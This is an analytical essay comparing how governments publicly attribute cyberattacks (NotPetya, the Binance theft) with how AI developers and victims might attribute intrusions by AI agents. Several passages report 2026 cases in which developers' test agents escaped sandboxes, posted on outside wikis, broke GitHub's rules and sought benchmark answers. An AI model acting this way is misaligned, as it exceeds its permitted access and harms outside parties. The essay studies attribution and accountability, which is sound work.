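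On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic had found its first cases itself, so other developers could conclude that searching for cases is risky. However, Anthropic's misuse of government websites and its strained relations with the administration may also explain the FTC's attention.

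The FTC can compel answers that outside researchers and members of Congress have failed to get, such as the date OpenAI first linked the wiki posts to its own agents. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so the public may not learn that date unless the agency sues or settles.

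## NotPetya: how states attribute intrusions in public

Governments cannot order a foreign intelligence service to produce its records, as a regulator can with OpenAI or Anthropic, so when they suspect one of carrying out an intrusion, they often turn to public attribution. They name the party they hold responsible, usually without revealing how they know. The standard example is NotPetya, a malware attack of June 2017. The practice is based on the assumption that the accused acted on purpose and will never release its records, which does not fit the AI developers in the 2026 cases well.

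### The attack and the accusation

On 27 June 2017, attackers distributed a malicious update to the accounting software MeDoc, according to the security firm Tripwire. The malware, NotPetya, looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* describes this as a disguise for an attack meant mainly to disrupt Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. The malware soon spread to other countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital network that lost its surgery, radiology and cardiology systems for about a week.

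Britain publicly blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. Analysts at the National Cyber Security Centre first assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly responsible" for carrying it out. The government then judged, from that assessment and "the broader context", that the Kremlin was responsible, which was a political decision about who should answer for the attack. Computer Weekly's *UK Foreign Office minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* notes that the analysts had used their highest level of assessment. On the scale British intelligence analysts use today, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%.

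The United States followed within hours. CNN (2018) quotes a White House statement that called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and promised "international consequences". An official would not say what these might be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The Council on Foreign Relations (2018), a US think tank, points out that the other governments did not threaten consequences in their statements.

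The Australian Government (2018) followed the next day but blamed "Russian state sponsored actors", a phrase that could also cover contractors or criminals working for the state. It relied on its own intelligence agencies and on consultation with the US and Britain. Estonia's foreign minister also condemned the attack, according to *Estonia condemns Russia's cyberattack against Ukraine* (The Baltic Times, 2018).

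Four governments made much the same accusation, but not independently, since Australia had consulted two of the others. An ally's support still makes the accusation somewhat more credible, because the ally has reason to check the evidence before it damages its own relations with Russia. A joint accusation also makes it harder for the accused to retaliate against a single country.

The British statement described the attack's targets and disguise but included no malware analysis, server addresses or intercepted messages. The Kremlin "categorically" denied the allegations and called them "Russophobic", according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018).

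### What governments published later

| Date | Who acted | Whom they named | What they made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Britain, the US, Australia and others | Russia's government or military | Their conclusion, the targets and the damage |
| July 2020 | The EU | A unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency | Short written reasons for the sanctions |
| October 2020 | A US grand jury | Six GRU officers | Each officer's alleged part in the attacks |

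The EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in response to NotPetya and other operations. EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* lists six people and three organisations that received travel bans and asset freezes. The GRU unit was among them. Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime* reports that the unit's listing describes it as closely linked to Sandworm, the hacking group that investigators believe carried out NotPetya.

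The reasons in these listings are mostly assertions about who is connected to whom. For example, the Council of the European Union sanctioned a Chinese man, Gao Qiang, over a different operation because he was associated with a hacking group's servers and had worked for a company that supported the operation. The listing does not show how investigators established either fact. But he could respond, and the Council must review a listing if someone presents substantial new evidence. Russia had no procedure like this for contesting the 2018 statements.

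The EU also avoided formally blaming Russia when it sanctioned part of the Russian military for NotPetya. It could do this because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019), which created the sanctions, says that imposing them does not attribute an attack to a state. Each member government decides for itself whether to attribute an attack.

The US charges were the most specific. The U.S. Department of Justice said that four of the six officers had developed components of NotPetya, but its announcement does not explain how investigators knew who wrote which part. A trial would force prosecutors to show this, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely and the officers remain legally innocent. The department thanked Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments for their help. The technology companies were witnesses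 in this case, whereas an AI company whose own agent breaks in is both the main witness and the suspect.

### Deciding whether to name anyone

Egloff argues in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that public attribution serves different functions in the short, medium and long term. A government may want to warn other potential victims, force the attackers to rebuild their tools, or establish that certain behaviour is unacceptable. It may also want to build support among allies or show that its intelligence agencies are worth their budgets.

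Scholars group the main considerations in these decisions into the intelligence, the severity of the incident, the political situation, and what the government can do afterwards. A Dutch case shows how these interact. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four GRU officers in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment to hack its wifi. The government waited almost six months to announce this.

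The intelligence was excellent, and the Dutch could display the men's passports and even a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport without exposing a secret source. The attempted hack had done little damage, but Russia was already in a dispute with several Western countries over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in England. The delay gave the Netherlands and Britain time to gather support, and 17 other states backed them within about a day.

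NotPetya did far more damage, but the governments published much less of their evidence. A government that publishes an intercepted message may lose the ability to intercept the next one, so what it publishes depends on how it learned the facts as well as how sure it is.

Researchers at Columbia University examined public disclosures about nine state-linked hacking groups and concluded that the disclosures had failed if they were meant to deter the groups. The disclosures did, however, appear to make the groups pause.

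Public attribution is nevertheless common. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* compares 164 official attributions by four countries, two-thirds of them by the United States. It finds no clear shared understanding of how to make them responsibly. Egloff and Wenger (2019) complain that attributions by states and security companies often lack transparency and that outsiders cannot verify them.

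In 2015, a UN group of government-appointed experts agreed that states should substantiate accusations against other states. It also warned that tracing activity to a country's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. A second group repeated both points in 2021 and advised states to consider the technical evidence, the wider context and the scale of the harm before reaching a conclusion.

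"Substantiate" is vague, because neither group said how much evidence a state must produce or who should see it. Britain's attorney general said in May 2018 that international law does not require a state to publish its evidence. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* asks for "reasonable transparency", a sensible aim, but one that a government can easily claim to have met.

### Binance: an accusation in two days

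Governments can now name a culprit much faster. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 31 October, the FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI gave no confidence level in the quoted statement.

The FBI had a practical reason to hurry, which was to stop the stolen money from moving. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI published the addresses of cryptocurrency wallets holding the money and asked companies to block transactions with them. About $3 billion had been frozen by the time Greig wrote. The addresses would have been useful even if the FBI was wrong about North Korea, because companies can block stolen money without knowing who stole it.

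The addresses are also better public evidence than Britain or America offered for NotPetya in February 2018. Anyone can follow the payments, since most cryptocurrency transactions are public, but the transactions do not show who controls a wallet. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor, the group the FBI named, quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers, so someone following the payments may be tracking the launderers instead of the hackers.

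The FBI's accusation was plausible before anyone examined the evidence. Greig cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that North Korea accounts for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. An investigator who starts from a 90% probability on that basis is relying on earlier attributions being correct. If the estimate already includes the Binance theft, the reasoning is also circular.

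Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed the accusation as "a trite provocation", according to Kim and Kim (2026) in *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. South Korea said it was cooperating closely with Washington.

### Applying these practices to AI developers

Confidence levels carry over well to intrusions by AI agents, provided that investigators give one for each claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim is 95% sure that developer A's model broke in. If it was A's model, there is a 70% chance that A was running it, and if A was running it, there is a 5% chance that A meant it to break in. The probability that A was running the intruder is then about 67%, and the probability that A deliberately attacked the victim is about 3%. The victim would therefore almost certainly be wrong to say "A attacked us", even if it was "almost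 certain" that the model was A's.

The UN experts' warning about territory also applies to cloud companies. Traffic from a cloud company, such as the Azure traffic on the German wiki, does not prove that any particular customer was responsible, just as traffic from a country's network does not prove that its government was.

A joint statement attributing an AI agent's intrusion needs different participants from one attributing NotPetya. Allied governments can contribute their own intelligence about Russia, but they are unlikely to have their own records of a test inside an AI company. If they all rely on the developer's account, as Congress did when it repeated Anthropic's claim about GTG-1002, their agreement adds very little. A joint account by the developer and the victim is stronger evidence because each has records the other lacks. For example, Hugging Face and OpenAI could match credentials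 only by comparing records.

The secrecy around sources also needs to change. A developer that says when an alert went off does not expose a spy or an intercept. It may have other good reasons to withhold records, such as users' privacy or a flaw the victim has not yet fixed. Those reasons justify removing details or letting an outside reviewer read the logs in confidence, but not asking the public to take the whole account on trust.

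Of the ways states handle attribution, staying silent is the least suitable for developers. A government sometimes stays quiet about an intruder so that it can keep watching, usually to protect itself or an ally. A developer doesn't need to keep watching, because it can stop its agent. If it stays silent, it protects itself, and the victim may not know that it needs to change its passwords. A short delay before public disclosure can give the victim time to fix a flaw, but the developer should tell the victim during that delay.

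A company's denial deserves more weight than a state's. Russia's denial over NotPetya, like China's over GTG-1002, is almost no evidence of innocence. Suppose an innocent developer would always deny an accusation, but a guilty one would do so only half the time, because courts and regulators could later obtain its logs. If an investigator was 70% sure the developer was guilty, a denial would lower that to about 54%. It would lower it less if nobody was likely to check the logs. A developer that has not searched its records may also deny an intrusion in good faith and be wrong.

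The EU's cyber sanctions are poorly suited to accidents. The Council of the European Union's decision defines cyberattacks to include any unauthorised access to an information system, and it allows sanctions on people who facilitate attacks "by action or omission". But its introduction says that sanctions should focus on attacks that are "wilfully carried out", so a test that escapes its sandbox would not normally qualify. The EU also has less need for sanctions against a company that sells products in Europe, since it can use its courts and the AI Office.

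Public blame may influence a developer more than it influences a spy agency, because a developer has customers. But blame can also help the party named. A terrorist group that disables a government website may welcome it because it makes the group look powerful. A developer whose model finds unknown flaws gets some of the same benefit, so publicity alone is an unreliable punishment.

### An independent body to check the evidence

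In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Technical and policy experts from universities, companies and research groups would investigate major incidents with the victims' cooperation and publish their findings. RAND left governments out of the membership so that the group would not seem to speak for any of them. Egloff and Wenger also want international mechanisms to strengthen trust in attribution, but they would involve states alongside companies and civil society.

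Nobody seems to have created the consortium RAND described. Its main difficulty is that intelligence agencies hold much of the best evidence about state hackers and do not want to share it, and the accused state will not cooperate. The consortium would therefore depend on technical clues from victims and security firms, and an attacker can fake those clues.

Outsiders have a better chance of investigating AI developers than states, because the decisive evidence in an accident is often in company logs, which they can read without exposing intelligence sources. METR and Redwood Research did roughly this kind of review at OpenAI, though the company invited them and set the terms.

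A permanent body would not have to accept such terms if governments gave it legal power to demand records after a serious intrusion, but it would then depend on governments, which RAND wanted to avoid. That dependence seems acceptable for an accidental intrusion by a domestic company, because the government is not usually a suspect. It would be bad if the agent were working for that government, or if the developer were in a rival country that refused to cooperate.

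A body like this could do little about privately run open-weight models, for which no developer has the logs.

### When a state answers for a company's agent

An American company's agent that enters a foreign system does not automatically make the United States responsible. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in 2001. A state answers for its own agencies and officials. It answers for a private company only in limited situations:

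- The law has given the company governmental powers, and it was using them.
- The company was acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later acknowledges the company's conduct and adopts it as its own.

The second situation is the hardest to establish. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contras, a rebel group in Nicaragua. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice still did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

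A government's ordinary influence over an AI company falls well short of that. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for Carnegie Europe, describes a US military contract with OpenAI and an order that made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two models. The contract and the order show how closely the US government is involved with these companies, but they would not make it responsible for a hacking test that OpenAI designed and ran itself.

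The 2026 case closest to state responsibility involved Britain's AI Security Institute, whose agents broke GitHub's rules during a test. The institute is part of the British government, so its conduct counts as Britain's, even if officials made a mistake or exceeded their instructions. Britain broke international law only if that conduct also breached an obligation owed to another state, and governments disagree about whether an intrusion that causes no damage does so. Britain has argued that no specific rule protects a state's sovereignty from cyber operations that fall short of intervention in that state's affairs.

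A state's responsibility does not generally depend on whether it meant to do harm, although some rules require intent. Csernatoni and Pawlak worry that existing frameworks assume a human-controlled operation whose intent investigators can trace to a state. An agent that chooses its own targets makes intent harder to trace. They acknowledge that states remain legally responsible for operations they deploy, so the difficulty is mostly one of evidence. If a ministry deploys an agent that attacks a hospital by mistake, the victim has to show that the ministry operated the agent, but not that anyone chose the hospital as a target.

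Contractors could make this much harder to show. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect that security firms and other proxies may be among the first to use autonomous agents for attacks. A company might then work for the government one day and run its own experiments the next, using the same model and servers, so that only its instructions and contracts would distinguish the two.

### The disputed duty to stop harm

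A state that is not responsible for a company's intrusion might still be responsible for failing to stop it. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence".

Governments disagree about whether this is a binding rule for cyber operations. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it is. The United States, Britain and Israel have questioned whether enough states treat it as law. The UN experts listed a similar commitment in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. The 2021 group of experts added that a state need not monitor all activity on its territory.

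The duty might require little in a case like the German wiki. OpenAI's agents posted there for weeks, but there is no public sign that American officials knew, and a government cannot knowingly tolerate activity it is unaware of. The harm may also have been too slight to violate Germany's rights.

Reporting laws could change this. If a report under Representative Moran's bill described an agent that was still active in a German company's network, the United States would know about it. Under the French and German view of the law, the United States would then have to take reasonable steps to stop the agent. It would still know about the agent if the report were confidential, so a government that receives such reports should have a way to warn victims abroad.

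A state might also learn enough from past incidents to expect more. The intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models make it harder for the United States to argue that it could not foresee a model escaping from a test. But the duty usually concerns activity the state knows about, and a general risk supports a claim less strongly than a specific warning.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

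A victim that wrongly blames a state for an accidental intrusion may impose sanctions or strike back. This mistake is easier to make when the agent is more capable, because analysts have often treated skill as a sign of state involvement.

The RubyGems flood showed how this could begin. Edwards wondered whether someone was demonstrating an ability to attack government systems. He or she did not accuse a state, but another analyst might have if the targets had been more important and the political climate worse.

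Suppose a foreign ministry finds an intruder using an American model and an American cloud service. Its analysts start out 95% sure that US intelligence is responsible and give an accident 5%, which is odds of 19 to 1. The intruder's skill fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't change the odds. Then they discover that the agent ignored diplomatic files and searched for the answers to a benchmark. If that behavior is 20 times as likely in an accident as in an intelligence operation, the odds that US intelligence is responsible fall to 19 to 20, or about even. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why analysts should examine strange or worthless targets instead of explaining them away.

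Csernatoni and Pawlak published their paper on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion. They warned that without better information about how agents behave, the EU would struggle to tell isolated malfunctions from the start of an autonomous campaign. They also expected machine-generated false signals and hallucinations to cause more attribution errors. Hugging Face's wrong guesses about its intruder soon illustrated the first problem.

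They recommend shared channels for reporting strange behaviour by agents and common standards for classifying failures. The channels would help most if developers outside the EU also used them, because a European agency cannot recognise an American company's accident from European victims' logs alone.

Public reactions to the developers' accidents have so far come mainly from legislators, prosecutors and regulators. This is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about the more dangerous case of an unexplained agent in a Chinese or Russian military network. In the accidents so far, the companies had admitted the intrusions before most officials responded, the harm was limited, and most of the known victims were in friendly countries.

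The developer's government could try to calm such a crisis by explaining that a company had lost control of a test. But a government whose spies had been caught might say the same, so the other side would have little reason to believe the explanation without records it could examine. Logs that an outside body had stored before the dispute would be more convincing than logs the company produced afterwards. The United States might still refuse to show a rival how its most advanced models work.

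In 2024 UN members launched a global directory of officials to contact about serious cyber incidents, which has made it easier for states to reach one another. Kastelic (2023), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how to attribute incidents without escalating a dispute.

The victim's government could also contact the developer privately before accusing anyone. An honest company might resolve the question quickly, as OpenAI did once it had identified its agents. But if the intruder is really a foreign spy agency using the company's model, the enquiry could alert the agency that it has been found, and the victim would lose the chance to keep watching it.
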